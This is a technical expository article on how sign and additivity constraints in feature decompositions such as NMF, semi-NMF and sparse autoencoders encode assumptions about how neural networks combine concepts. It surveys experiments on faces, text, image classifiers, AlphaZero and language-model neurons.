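# Sign and additivity constraints in feature decompositions: what they assume about how models combine concepts

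## How an activation is written as a sum of features, and where the rules on sign enter

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The vector often contains thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

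Researchers who study the inner workings of networks look for meaning in directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation vector ("raise the third number, lower the tenth"). A feature is a direction that stands for one concept. To read an activation vector, researchers write it as a sum of features, each in some amount, and most current methods forbid negative amounts. This rule implies a theory of how networks combine concepts, in which each concept is either absent or present to some degree, and nothing lies below absence. Researchers use these sums to look for deception and bias inside models, so what the sums can and cannot express matters in practice.

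### The formula

The sum has this form:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Here x is the activation vector. Each d is an atom, a feature direction of length one, and the n atoms make up the dictionary. Each z is a coefficient, a number that gives the amount of its atom. The vector b is called the bias. The coefficients change from input to input, while the atoms and the bias stay fixed. The symbol ≈ means that the sum may not equal x exactly.

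Bricken and colleagues applied this formula to a layer of 512 units, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. When there are more atoms than numbers in x, the same vector can have many codes (sets of coefficients). Methods usually choose a sparse code, which has few nonzero coefficients. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to produce such codes. Its encoder computes the coefficients from x, and its decoder computes the sum. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its coefficient and atom, is called a latent.

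The formula rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks store concepts as directions and combine them by adding. The hypothesis has two versions, which differ on sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lets the coefficients be any real numbers. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires non-negative coefficients by definition, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives the non-negative version as the one that work on sparse autoencoders commonly assumes. Both versions predict that concepts are directions, so evidence for that prediction alone does not favour non-negative coefficients.

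### Three rules that come apart

Discussions of "non-negative" or "additive" features often run three rules together.

One rule on sign is that no coefficient z may be negative. Bricken and colleagues' encoder enforces this with ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Two common variants are JumpReLU, which also sets small positive values to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three functions from optimisation problems that require z ≥ 0.

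Another rule is that no entry of any atom d may be negative. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), known for splitting photographs of faces into parts, imposes both this rule and the rule on coefficients, so the terms in its sums can't cancel each other. But activation vectors usually contain negative numbers. Barez and colleagues note that work on networks has therefore mostly turned to semi-NMF, which keeps the rule on coefficients but lets atoms have negative entries. Sparse autoencoders do the same.

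A sparse autoencoder forbids negative amounts of a feature, but its features can still partly cancel each other because atoms can have negative entries. For example, adding one unit each of the atoms (1,1) and (0,−1) gives (1,0) (ignoring the requirement that atoms have length one). The second coordinates cancel even though both coefficients are positive.

The remaining rule, additivity, requires the rebuilding step to be a plain sum. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes that "linear" should mean that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of the same vector. Neither property determines whether the scale can be negative. A decoder can also drop additivity and keep non-negative coefficients, as in *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026). Its decoder adds terms that depend on products such as zᵢzⱼ, so a pair of active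 features contributes a vector of its own. That vector can point in any direction, so two features with positive coefficients can jointly lower a quantity that either would raise alone.

The sign rules determine which vectors a method can reconstruct. If coefficients can have either sign, the reachable vectors form a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through zero. With only non-negative coefficients, they form a cone, the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of the atoms. If the atoms also have no negative entries, the cone lies inside the non-negative orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative (in two dimensions, the upper right quarter).

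| Method | Coefficients | Atoms | Rebuilding step | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | either sign | either sign, at right angles | plain sum, measured from the mean | subspace through the mean |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | plain sum | cone inside the orthant |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | either sign | plain sum | cone |
| Classical sparse coding | either sign | either sign | plain sum of few atoms | many small subspaces |
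| ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders | non-negative | either sign | plain sum of few atoms, plus bias | many small cones, starting at the bias |
| Signed autoencoders | either sign | either sign | plain sum of few atoms, plus bias | many small subspaces through the bias |
| Decoders with product terms (PolySAE) | non-negative | either sign | sum plus products | curved set, in general no cone |

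*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical sparse coding, from which sparse autoencoders descend, uses signed coefficients. Sparse autoencoders introduced the sign constraint. Signed autoencoders, including those proposed by Wieciech and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, remove it.

### What the rule on coefficients costs

In a two-dimensional example with atoms (1,0) and (0,1) and no bias, signed coefficients of 2 and −1 reconstruct the activation vector (2,−1) exactly. If the coefficients must be non-negative, the second can get no closer to −1 than 0. The best coefficients are then 2 and 0, which reconstruct (2,0) and leave an error of length 1.

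Adding a third atom, (0,−1), allows the exact non-negative code (2,0,1). This is sign splitting, in which two latents with opposite atoms replace one signed coefficient. The dictionary grows from two atoms to three, but only two are active, so by the usual measure the non-negative code is as sparse as the signed one. If every atom needed an opposite, the dictionary would double in size. Wieciech and colleagues object that the second atom of such a pair uses up capacity without adding to the set of vectors that the dictionary can reach.

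Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that adding one atom, rather than doubling the number of atoms, is always enough to turn an exact signed code into an exact non-negative one. The extra atom is minus the sum of all the others, so for the atoms (1,0) and (0,1) it is (−1,−1). All the atoms now sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. The amount needed is just enough to raise the most negative coefficient to zero. For (2,−1) that amount is 1, and the code becomes (3,0,1), which gives 3·(1,0) + 1·(−1,−1) = (2,−1).

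This construction adds only one atom, but it makes the code much less sparse. Suppose there are a hundred atoms and the signed code has a single active one, with coefficient −1. Adding 1 to every coefficient makes that atom inactive and activates the other ninety-nine, plus the extra one. Sign splitting would need only one active atom. A large dictionary can thus represent every vector in the space with non-negative coefficients, and the sign constraint matters because it limits which vectors the dictionary can represent with few atoms.

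Perfect reconstruction with few active atoms is weak evidence that the atoms are the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers data that vary along a single direction v, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The natural non-negative dictionary contains v and −v. But two atoms that lean 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides sum to v, so equal amounts of both reconstruct any positive multiple of v, and their opposites reconstruct the negative multiples. Other angles also work, so infinitely many TopK autoencoders have zero error if they may use two active atoms. Someone who interpreted these atoms one at a time would never find v. The same problem arises with signed coefficients, so the sign constraint is not its cause.

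### Where zero lies

Whether a coefficient is negative depends on the choice of origin, just as the same temperature is −1 degree Celsius or about 272 kelvin. In the example, moving the bias from (0,0) to (0,−3) leaves (2,−1) − (0,−3) = (2,2) to encode, and the original two atoms give a non-negative, exact code for it.

Methods differ in which point they treat as zero. Principal component analysis uses the mean of the data, and Zhu and colleagues note that classical dictionary learning often subtracts the mean as well. The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues learns a bias and subtracts it from every activation vector before encoding. Work on changing a model's behaviour often uses the average activation on a set of baseline prompts as the zero point.

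Gillis and Kumar prove that no extra atom is needed exactly when all the non-zero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some flat boundary through zero. Data measured from their own mean can never meet this condition, because vectors that average to zero cannot all lie strictly on one side. If zero is far enough from the data, the condition always holds. The dispute over sign is still more than bookkeeping, because the position of zero also affects sparsity. With the bias at (0,−3), the second coefficient is zero only for inputs whose second number is −3, and if such inputs are rare, that latent is active nearly all the time. A sparse code needs its zero where most inputs are. That place is easy to find for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which most texts do not mention, and amounts below it have no obvious use. It is much less clear where the zero of "formal versus casual" should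 be.

The same question arises in the two standard tests of a feature, steering and ablation. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the matching behaviour appears or grows. The steering vector is often the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts. Ablation means removing the part of the activation that lies along the direction, to see whether the behaviour fades. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats these tests as complementary, so a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should pass both.

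The choice of reference point, however, affects what an intervention such as ablation does to an activation, and so how the model behaves. Ablating the feature (0,1) from (2,−1) by setting it to zero gives (2,0), which *raises* the amount of the feature from −1 to 0. If the reference point is (0,−3), removing the feature should instead give (2,−3), which lowers the amount to −3. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers replace the activations of a component with zero and others with their mean. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make the reference point an explicit part of the decomposition and show that earlier steering methods each use only some of the decomposition's terms. On ten models, their method controlled refusals more precisely than the earlier ones.

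### A stored sum and the computation behind it

Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, the activation vector at each token position is a running total called the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each component of each layer takes the total as input, computes an output and adds it to the total. As Barez and colleagues explain, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus all outputs so far. They leave aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step, which they treat as a reweighting of the terms.

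The terms of that sum are the outputs of components, so the sum doesn't prove that concepts add. Whether the total is also a sparse sum of concepts is a separate, empirical question. Each component also computes its output non-linearly. Suppose that s and c are 1 when "star" and "coffee", respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent, and that a component adds a "Starbucks" atom in the amount ReLU(s + c − 1). The amount is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The stored vector is then a sum of three atoms with non-negative coefficients, but the Starbucks coefficient depends on the combination of star and coffee. Koromilas and colleagues grant that an ordinary autoencoder can give Starbucks its own atom, but they object that the dictionary then doesn't show how the compound came from its parts.

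Subtraction can disappear in the same way. When a component writes a concept in the amount ReLU(s − t), t reduces the amount, but only the result, which is positive or zero, reaches the residual stream. A later component may also write the opposite of what an earlier one wrote, leaving nothing along that direction for an autoencoder trained on the total to recover. So a non-negative code can fit well even when the computation involves a good deal of cancelling. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) treats a decoder as a hypothesis about how representations are built from concepts, and there are three competing hypotheses. The first is that concepts are parts, so a network represents its input by adding up the concepts present, none of them in a negative amount. The second is that concepts are axes, many of which have two ends, such as hot and cold, and the sign of the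 coefficient indicates which end the input is nearer to. The third is that concepts interact, so what one concept contributes depends on which others are active, and a plain sum is inadequate even if it allows negative amounts.

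## The view that concepts are parts that only add

The view that concepts are parts comes from work in 1999 by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, of Bell Laboratories and MIT, who applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to photographs and encyclopedia articles. They argued that we perceive a face as a nose, a mouth and other parts, none of which can be present in a negative amount. A method that can only add should therefore find parts more easily than one that can also subtract. They also compared this constraint to firing rates in the brain, which cannot be negative.

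A second argument for this view is that non-negative decompositions are easier to interpret. In a signed sum, other terms can cancel a feature that has a large coefficient, and its atom then makes sense only together with the atoms that offset it. If all atoms and coefficients are non-negative, no term can cancel another, so a person can interpret one atom at a time. The argument requires both atoms and coefficients to be non-negative, but most work on language models constrains only the coefficients.

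### Faces and encyclopedia articles

Lee and Seung used 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand, each 19 by 19 pixels. Each photograph is a list of 361 nonnegative brightness values that replaces the activation vector x in the formula. They compared three methods of rebuilding all the photographs, each using 49 atoms, which are themselves small images.

Vector quantization allows one atom per photograph, so its 49 atoms were typical whole faces. Principal component analysis allows any amount of every atom, positive or negative. Its atoms also covered the whole face, some of them like distorted portraits, and many had no obvious meaning because they cancelled one another when combined. The NMF atoms were small patches that showed mouths, noses and other facial parts in several positions and shapes. Both tables contained many zeros, because each atom covered a small region and each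 face used only some of the atoms.

For the text experiment, they counted how often each of 15,276 words occurred in each of 30,991 articles of the Grolier encyclopedia, and factorized the table of counts into 200 "semantic features", which are lists of weighted words. The article on the United States Constitution was represented as a sum in which a feature with "supreme" and "court" and another with "president" and "congress" had high weights, while features about flowers and disease did not. The word "lead" was prominent in two features, with "metal" and "copper" in one and "rules" and "law" in the other, so the method had separated two meanings that share a spelling.

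Text suits the view well. An article is about a few topics out of many, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of botany in an article on the Constitution would mean. Lee and Seung thought it unrealistic to give each article a single topic, as vector quantization would, or some amount of every topic, often a negative amount, as principal component analysis would.

### Why a ban on cancelling produces zeros

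If a sum of non-negative terms equals zero, every term in it is zero. So if a pixel in a photograph is black, an exact non-negative reconstruction can use only atoms that are black at that pixel, and every other atom must get a coefficient of zero. With a signed method, one atom can brighten the pixel and another can darken it again.

The procedure that Lee and Seung used shows this pressure at work. It starts from random positive numbers and repeatedly multiplies each coefficient by a correction factor:

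new zₐ = old zₐ × Σᵢ dₐ(i) · x(i) / x̂(i)

Here i runs over the pixels, dₐ(i) is the value of atom a at pixel i, and x̂ is the current reconstruction. The procedure scales each atom so that its entries sum to one, instead of giving it length one, so the factor is a weighted average of the ratio x/x̂ over the pixels that the atom covers. If the reconstruction is too dark there, the factor exceeds 1 and the coefficient grows. A matching rule multiplies each atom entry dₐ(i) by the sum of zₐ · x(i)/x̂(i) over all photographs, then rescales the atom. Because the rules only multiply by nonnegative numbers, no entry can become negative, and an entry that reaches zero stays there.

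Suppose a photograph has two pixels, (4,0), and is reconstructed from two atoms held fixed for now, a wide one, (½,½), and a narrow one, (1,0). Both coefficients start at 2, so the reconstruction is (3,1). The first update multiplies the wide atom's coefficient by ½·(4/3) + ½·(0/1) = 2/3 and the narrow atom's by 4/3. The coefficients become 1.33 and 2.67, then 0.80 and 3.20, then 0.44 and 3.56. The wide atom's coefficient shrinks toward zero because the atom adds brightness to a pixel that should be dark, and nothing can subtract it.

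These steps increase a score, the sum over all pixels and photographs of x·log x̂ − x̂, which measures how probable the data are if each pixel is a Poisson-distributed count with mean x̂. The steps lead to a local maximum, which may not be the best solution. Lee and Seung reported that the exact score mattered less than the ban on negative numbers, since minimizing squared error gave similar parts.

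Atoms compete when the coefficients are being found, even though the reconstruction only adds them. In the example, the narrow atom gains what the wide one loses. Lee and Seung noted that a neural network would need inhibitory connections to compute the coefficients from the image.

They expected NMF to have trouble with objects seen from very different viewpoints and with highly articulated objects, which would probably need several levels of parts. They did not claim that non-negativity is sufficient for learning parts. NMF also learns nothing about what they called the "syntactic" relationships between parts. It can list two eyes and a mouth, but neither table can hold a rule that the mouth belongs below the eyes.

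### When the parts are the true ones

Even if data really do consist of parts, NMF may not find them, because other parts may fit equally well. Donoho and Stodden framed this as a question about cones in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* A set of atoms fits the data exactly if the cone they generate contains every data point. Because the atoms can't have negative entries, the cone must also lie inside the non-negative orthant. The parts are therefore determined only if exactly one cone with the given number of atoms meets both conditions.

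Two data points in the plane show that the non-negativity rule doesn't always determine the atoms. The points (2,1) and (1,2) are sums of the atoms (1,0) and (0,1), since (2,1) = 2·(1,0) + 1·(0,1). The data points can also serve as their own atoms, with coefficients of 1 and 0, and the atoms (3,1) and (1,3) work too. Each pair of atoms spans a cone that contains the data and stays inside the orthant, so the rule allows all three. Donoho and Stodden show that this happens whenever every entry of the data is above some positive number, because there is then room to move the atoms a little.

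Suppose the data also include the points (1,0) and (0,1), which lie on the walls of the orthant. A sum of non-negative vectors can equal (1,0) only if every vector used in it points along (1,0), so one atom must lie there. For the same reason, the other must lie along (0,1). As in the argument about black pixels, the zeros in the data fix the parts, here up to order and scale.

The decomposition can be unique even if the data contain no pure examples of each part. In three dimensions, if the data fill a round cone that touches each of the orthant's three faces along a line, the whole orthant is the only possible answer. In cross-section, the cone is a circle inscribed in an equilateral triangle, and no other triangle can contain the circle and still fit inside the equilateral one.

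If atoms may have negative entries, they are no longer confined to the non-negative region, and they are no longer unique. Any cone that contains the data lies inside a wider one, whose atoms also fit the data. For example, even with (1,0) and (0,1) among the data, the atoms (3,−1) and (−1,3) fit exactly, since (1,0) = ⅜·(3,−1) + ⅛·(−1,3). Non-negative coefficients alone never determine a single set of atoms, so another constraint is needed, such as sparsity.

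Donoho and Stodden then describe a family of images for which NMF with the right number of atoms must recover the true parts. The images have to meet three conditions:

- Each image is a sum of non-negative parts in non-negative amounts. A part in one particular position, such as a raised left arm, has its own atom.
- Each such atom has separate support, in the sense that it has at least one pixel which it alone lights up.
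- The sampling is factorial: the data include every combination of the positions of all parts.

They tested the theory on 256 drawings of a swimmer, with a torso and four limbs that can each take four positions (4⁴ = 256). Lee and Seung's code recovered all 16 limb positions but didn't recover the torso as a separate part. The torso appears in every drawing, so the data don't determine which atom it belongs to, and traces of it appeared in several of the limb atoms.

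These conditions are demanding for concepts in a language model. Text does not contain all combinations of its topics, and some properties, such as being in English, may hold for nearly every input in a data set, as the torso does. The theorem gives a precise case in which the view is correct, but this case requires data with the right structure.

*Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) showed that whether a non-negative factorization of face images gives parts depends on how well the photographs are aligned and how sparse the researcher requires the atoms to be. Plain NMF again found parts in the original collection of faces. In a second collection, whose images were less well aligned, it produced atoms that covered the whole face, as another group had found before. Hoyer then added a setting for the sparseness of the atoms or the coefficients, from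 0 (all entries equal in size) to 1 (a single non-zero entry). A high enough sparseness for the atoms gave parts in the second collection too, while a sparseness of 0.2 gave whole faces in the original one.

Hoyer also tested NMF on patches of natural scenes, filtered so that their values could be positive or negative. To apply NMF, he split each patch into one channel for positive contrast and one for negative contrast, which amounts to sign splitting in the data. Plain NMF produced round blobs. NMF produced the oriented edges and lines that researchers regard as the best simple features for such images only when Hoyer set the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.85.

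### The same method inside image networks

Image classifiers were a natural next use for NMF because many of them apply ReLU, which makes their activations nonnegative, so NMF can factorize them directly. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) used the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19, which has one activation vector for each patch of the image. They stacked the vectors from a small set of related images into one table, factorized it into k atoms, and drew each atom's coefficients as a heat map over the images.

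For a set of photographs of a gymnast, a decomposition with one atom covered most of her body. With two atoms, it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it separated her arms from her legs, and the fourth atom picked out the balance beam. Collins and colleagues read this as a hierarchy inside the network. They also compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of animal parts, scoring each match by the shared area divided by the combined area. For cows, three atoms scored 41% on the head, 59% on the neck and torso and 22% on the legs. A method trained on labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%.

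The agreement with outlines that the factorization never used is good evidence that the network's activations group by body part. However, the researcher sets the level of detail by choosing k. With three atoms on motorbikes, two of them split the wheels into a top and a bottom half. The results also do not show that non-negativity was responsible for the agreement with the outlines. Collins and colleagues argue that cancellation makes principal components hard to interpret, but they compare their method with other methods for locating and outlining objects, not with a signed factorization of the same activations.

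In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) built a tool that uses NMF to explain a classifier's decisions. They cut images of one class into crops, factorized the crops' activations, and showed people the crops with the highest coefficients for each atom. In one example, a network had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential atoms stood for dirt and for ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

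To test whether such explanations help, they had people study a network's decisions and then predict its decisions on new images. The score is these people's accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. CRAFT scored 1.53 on images of huskies and wolves, compared with 1.34 for the best method that only highlights important regions and 1.15 for an earlier concept method based on clustering. On images of leaves, where everyone did fairly well, it scored 1.15 against 1.13. On two species of fox it scored 0.87, so people did worse with the explanations than without.

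Fel and colleagues also ran the method on a network with random weights, and it still produced atoms, which mostly reflected colours. NMF returns non-negative atoms from any non-negative table, so the existence of atoms does not show that a network has learned anything. But the atoms from the trained network looked very different, which means that training had added structure to the activations that the method could find. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization is not guaranteed to be unique, though their results varied little between runs.

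To rank the atoms in CRAFT, Fel and colleagues scale the coefficients by random amounts between 0 and 1 and measure how much the network's output varies because of each atom, including its interactions with other atoms. The ranking has to include interactions because, although the activation is a plain sum of parts by construction, the later layers that turn it into a decision are non-linear.

Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), treats concept extraction in general as dictionary learning. In this framing, clustering, principal component analysis and NMF solve the same problem under different constraints, and a ban on negative numbers is one of several constraints that a researcher could choose.

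### A chess network

Image classifiers learn from categories that people made, which might explain why people recognize the parts. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder test because it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to its network, whose activations are also non-negative. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Using 10,000 positions, they reduced the 256 numbers to amounts of 36 atoms in every block. This gave 720 atoms, which they viewed as patterns on the board.

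Some atoms were easy to interpret. One set marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally. In the first block, these atoms covered moves of at most three squares, and in later blocks they covered longer moves, as expected in a network where each step passes information only between neighbouring squares. An atom in the third block seemed to count the opponent's pieces that could move to a given square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

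Most atoms in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of atoms, that an activation may no longer concern the square it sits on, or that an atom may represent something too complex to recognize without first understanding earlier blocks. They add that even a convincing interpretation needs a quantitative test to be definitive, ideally one that changes the input and checks the response. The study therefore shows that a network trained without human examples contains some readable parts, but not that its later computation consists of parts.

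Some chess concepts in the same study are differences. To predict the network's estimate of who is winning, the researchers used one player's count of each type of piece, such as pawns or knights, minus the opponent's count. Each difference is negative when the opponent has more of that piece. A non-negative code that represents equality as zero would need two atoms for each difference, one for each player's lead.

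### Neurons in language models

The most recent work in this tradition drops one of the two sign rules. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) studied the MLP, a component of each transformer layer. Each of an MLP's thousands of neurons computes one number from the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. In many current models these numbers can be negative, so they used semi-NMF. An atom is then a group of neurons, and it raises the numbers of some and lowers the numbers of others.

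The argument about black pixels no longer works when atoms are signed. Requiring nonnegative coefficients is also a weak restriction on its own, because Gillis and Kumar showed that an exact fit needs at most one extra atom to satisfy it. Shafran and colleagues therefore imposed sparsity directly. During training, they kept only the largest 1% of each atom's entries by absolute value (5% for the small model GPT-2) and set the rest to zero. Keeping 5% or 10% instead mostly gave slightly worse results. The small groups of neurons are therefore partly a result of this setting, much as the local features were in Hoyer's experiments.

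Their main data were activations on 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts. They learned between 100 and 400 atoms from these activations, then ran two tests.

The first test measured detection. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, described each atom from the texts with the highest coefficients, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. Each atom's score was the logarithm of the ratio between how closely the activations matched it on the fitting sentences and how closely they matched it on the neutral ones. More than three quarters of the atoms scored above zero, meaning they responded more to their own concept than to neutral text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average score fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. Overall, the atoms did about as well as large public sparse autoencoders or better, and they beat small autoencoders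 that the researchers trained on the same sentences with the same number of latents.

The second test measured steering. The researchers gave the model the words "I think that", added an atom's direction at various strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations for the presence of the concept and for fluency, each from 0 to 2. Semi-NMF outperformed the sparse autoencoders in every layer they tested. It also often equalled or exceeded steering vectors made from the difference between two sets of sentences, a method that is given the concept in advance. The absolute scores were modest, with the combined score in Llama 3.1 averaging 0.45 out of 2 in the best layer and 0.10 in the first.

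These comparisons favour the method but provide little evidence about the sign constraint. Sparse autoencoders also have non-negative coefficients, so the constraint cannot explain the difference between them and semi-NMF. The small autoencoders were also hard to train on so little data, and many of their latents either responded too often or never became active. The steering test added each atom in one set of runs, subtracted it in another, and kept the better result. Shafran and colleagues did this because some atoms may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a high score can come from a negative amount of an atom, which the decomposition does not allow. The experiments also used fewer than 500 atoms, so it is unclear how the method behaves at the size of the public autoencoders.

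They then factorized the atoms themselves, which merged narrow concepts into broader ones, such as single days into "weekend". In a larger experiment on Llama 3.1, steering with a broad atom promoted 46% of the tokens that its narrower atoms promoted most strongly, compared with 5% for randomly matched atoms. They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the network. But the factorization fits the broad atoms so that their sums rebuild the narrow ones, and that alone would produce some overlap in effect. The comparison with randomly matched atoms doesn't rule out this explanation.

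Their experiment on the days of the week is more informative about adding and subtracting. They found that the atoms for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large they amplified these groups separately and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. Four of the eight groups gave these changes:

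| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday's own | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday's own | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |

Shafran and colleagues describe this as building a specific concept from additive blocks, which is accurate at the level of neurons, since "Tuesday" is the shared core plus a few more neurons. But those extra neurons favor Tuesday over Friday mostly by lowering Friday. The core alone leaves Tuesday 0.3 behind Friday. Assuming for illustration that the effects of the core and the extra neurons simply add, including Tuesday's own neurons puts Tuesday 2.6 ahead. Of that change of 2.9, 0.5 comes from raising Tuesday and 2.4 from lowering Friday.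 Thursday's neurons, by contrast, work mostly by raising Thursday.

The zero point matters here as well, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A fall for six days is therefore equivalent to a rise for everything else, and the table covers only the days. But the neurons for one day separate it from the others wherever the zero point is set. A positive amount of an atom can therefore count both for one concept and against its rivals, which can't be seen from the sign of the coefficient.

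## Language-model dictionaries that allow only non-negative activations

Shafran and colleagues fitted a few hundred atoms to 200 sentences. Sparse autoencoders also require non-negative coefficients but use much larger dictionaries, and they are the main reason work on language models treats features as non-negative. There are good arguments for doing so, but most of the evidence people cite for these dictionaries supports sparsity rather than non-negativity.

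### How an autoencoder computes its coefficients

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large collection of activation vectors, without labels. For each vector x, the encoder first computes one score per latent:

u = Wᵀx + bₑ

Each column of W is the pattern that one latent detects, and the latent's score measures how well x matches that pattern, plus a constant from bₑ. A nonlinearity such as ReLU turns the scores into coefficients z. The decoder then computes the sum Dz + b, where the columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts W, D and the two biases to reduce the squared reconstruction error while keeping z sparse.

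Zhu and colleagues derive the nonlinearity from sparse coding, the older problem of finding the code z that minimizes

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

Here R is a penalty that favours sparse codes and λ is its weight. The proximal gradient method, a standard way to solve this problem, alternates two moves. It first shifts z in the direction that lowers the error, giving a vector u. It then replaces u with the vector v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), so v stays close to u but has a lower penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step of size 1, the first move gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), the dot product of each atom with the activation after subtracting the bias. An autoencoder's scores have the same form, except that it learns W and bₑ freely instead of computing them from D and b. The encoder therefore performs one iteration of a method that normally takes many, and its nonlinearity is the second move.

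The penalty R determines the nonlinearity. If R is the sum of the coefficients and negative coefficients are forbidden, the second move minimizes ½(v − u)² + λv over v ≥ 0 for each latent. The minimum is at v = u − λ if that is positive and at 0 otherwise, which is ReLU shifted by λ. If R instead counts the nonzero coefficients, keeping a positive score u adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds u²/2. The objective is therefore smallest when scores above √(2λ) are kept and the rest are set to 0, which is JumpReLU. If R only forbids more than k nonzero coefficients, the result is TopK.

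All three penalties contain the condition z ≥ 0. Its effect is easy to see for three latents with scores of 3, 0.5 and −4, taking λ = 1 and k = 1:

| Penalty | With z ≥ 0 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of sizes | (2, 0, 0), ReLU | (2, 0, −3) |
| Number of nonzero coefficients | (3, 0, 0), JumpReLU | (3, 0, −4) |
| At most one nonzero coefficient | (3, 0, 0), TopK | (0, 0, −4) |

The third latent's score has the largest magnitude, but all three standard functions set it to zero. The codes in the right-hand column are about as sparse, so sparsity does not require the non-negativity rule. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls the rule a "common but non-essential" choice, and Zhu and colleagues omit it from their signed autoencoder, AbsTopK.

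In practice, TopK excludes negative coefficients because it ranks scores by signed value rather than absolute value. With thousands of latents, at least k scores are nearly always positive, so the k largest are positive and a separate ReLU is hardly needed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training went the same way with and without one.

### Why zero might be the lowest amount

One argument for allowing only non-negative activations, suggested by Lee and Seung's example of encyclopedia articles, is that most concepts are absent from most inputs. The absence of a concept doesn't mean its opposite is present, so zero is both the usual amount of such a concept and the lowest.

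Another argument comes from how layers store concepts. A layer with a few thousand dimensions seems to hold many more concepts than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this in small networks that compress a list of feature values f into fewer numbers, h = Wf, and read the list back as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

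The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, the network stores the first value minus the second:

| Feature values | Stored number | Before ReLU | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first two rows, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens in one of every 10,000 inputs on average if each feature appears independently in 1% of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two features become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU reader fails to recover approaches zero, while a purely linear reader always misses at least half.

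This sharing works only because both features are one-sided. If the first feature could also be negative, a stored −1 might mean either a negative amount of the first feature or a positive amount of the second, with no way to tell which. A network with limited space can therefore benefit from representing rare concepts in non-negative amounts. Because this storage argument concerns the network itself, it is stronger than the readability arguments, which concern the convenience of the person studying it.

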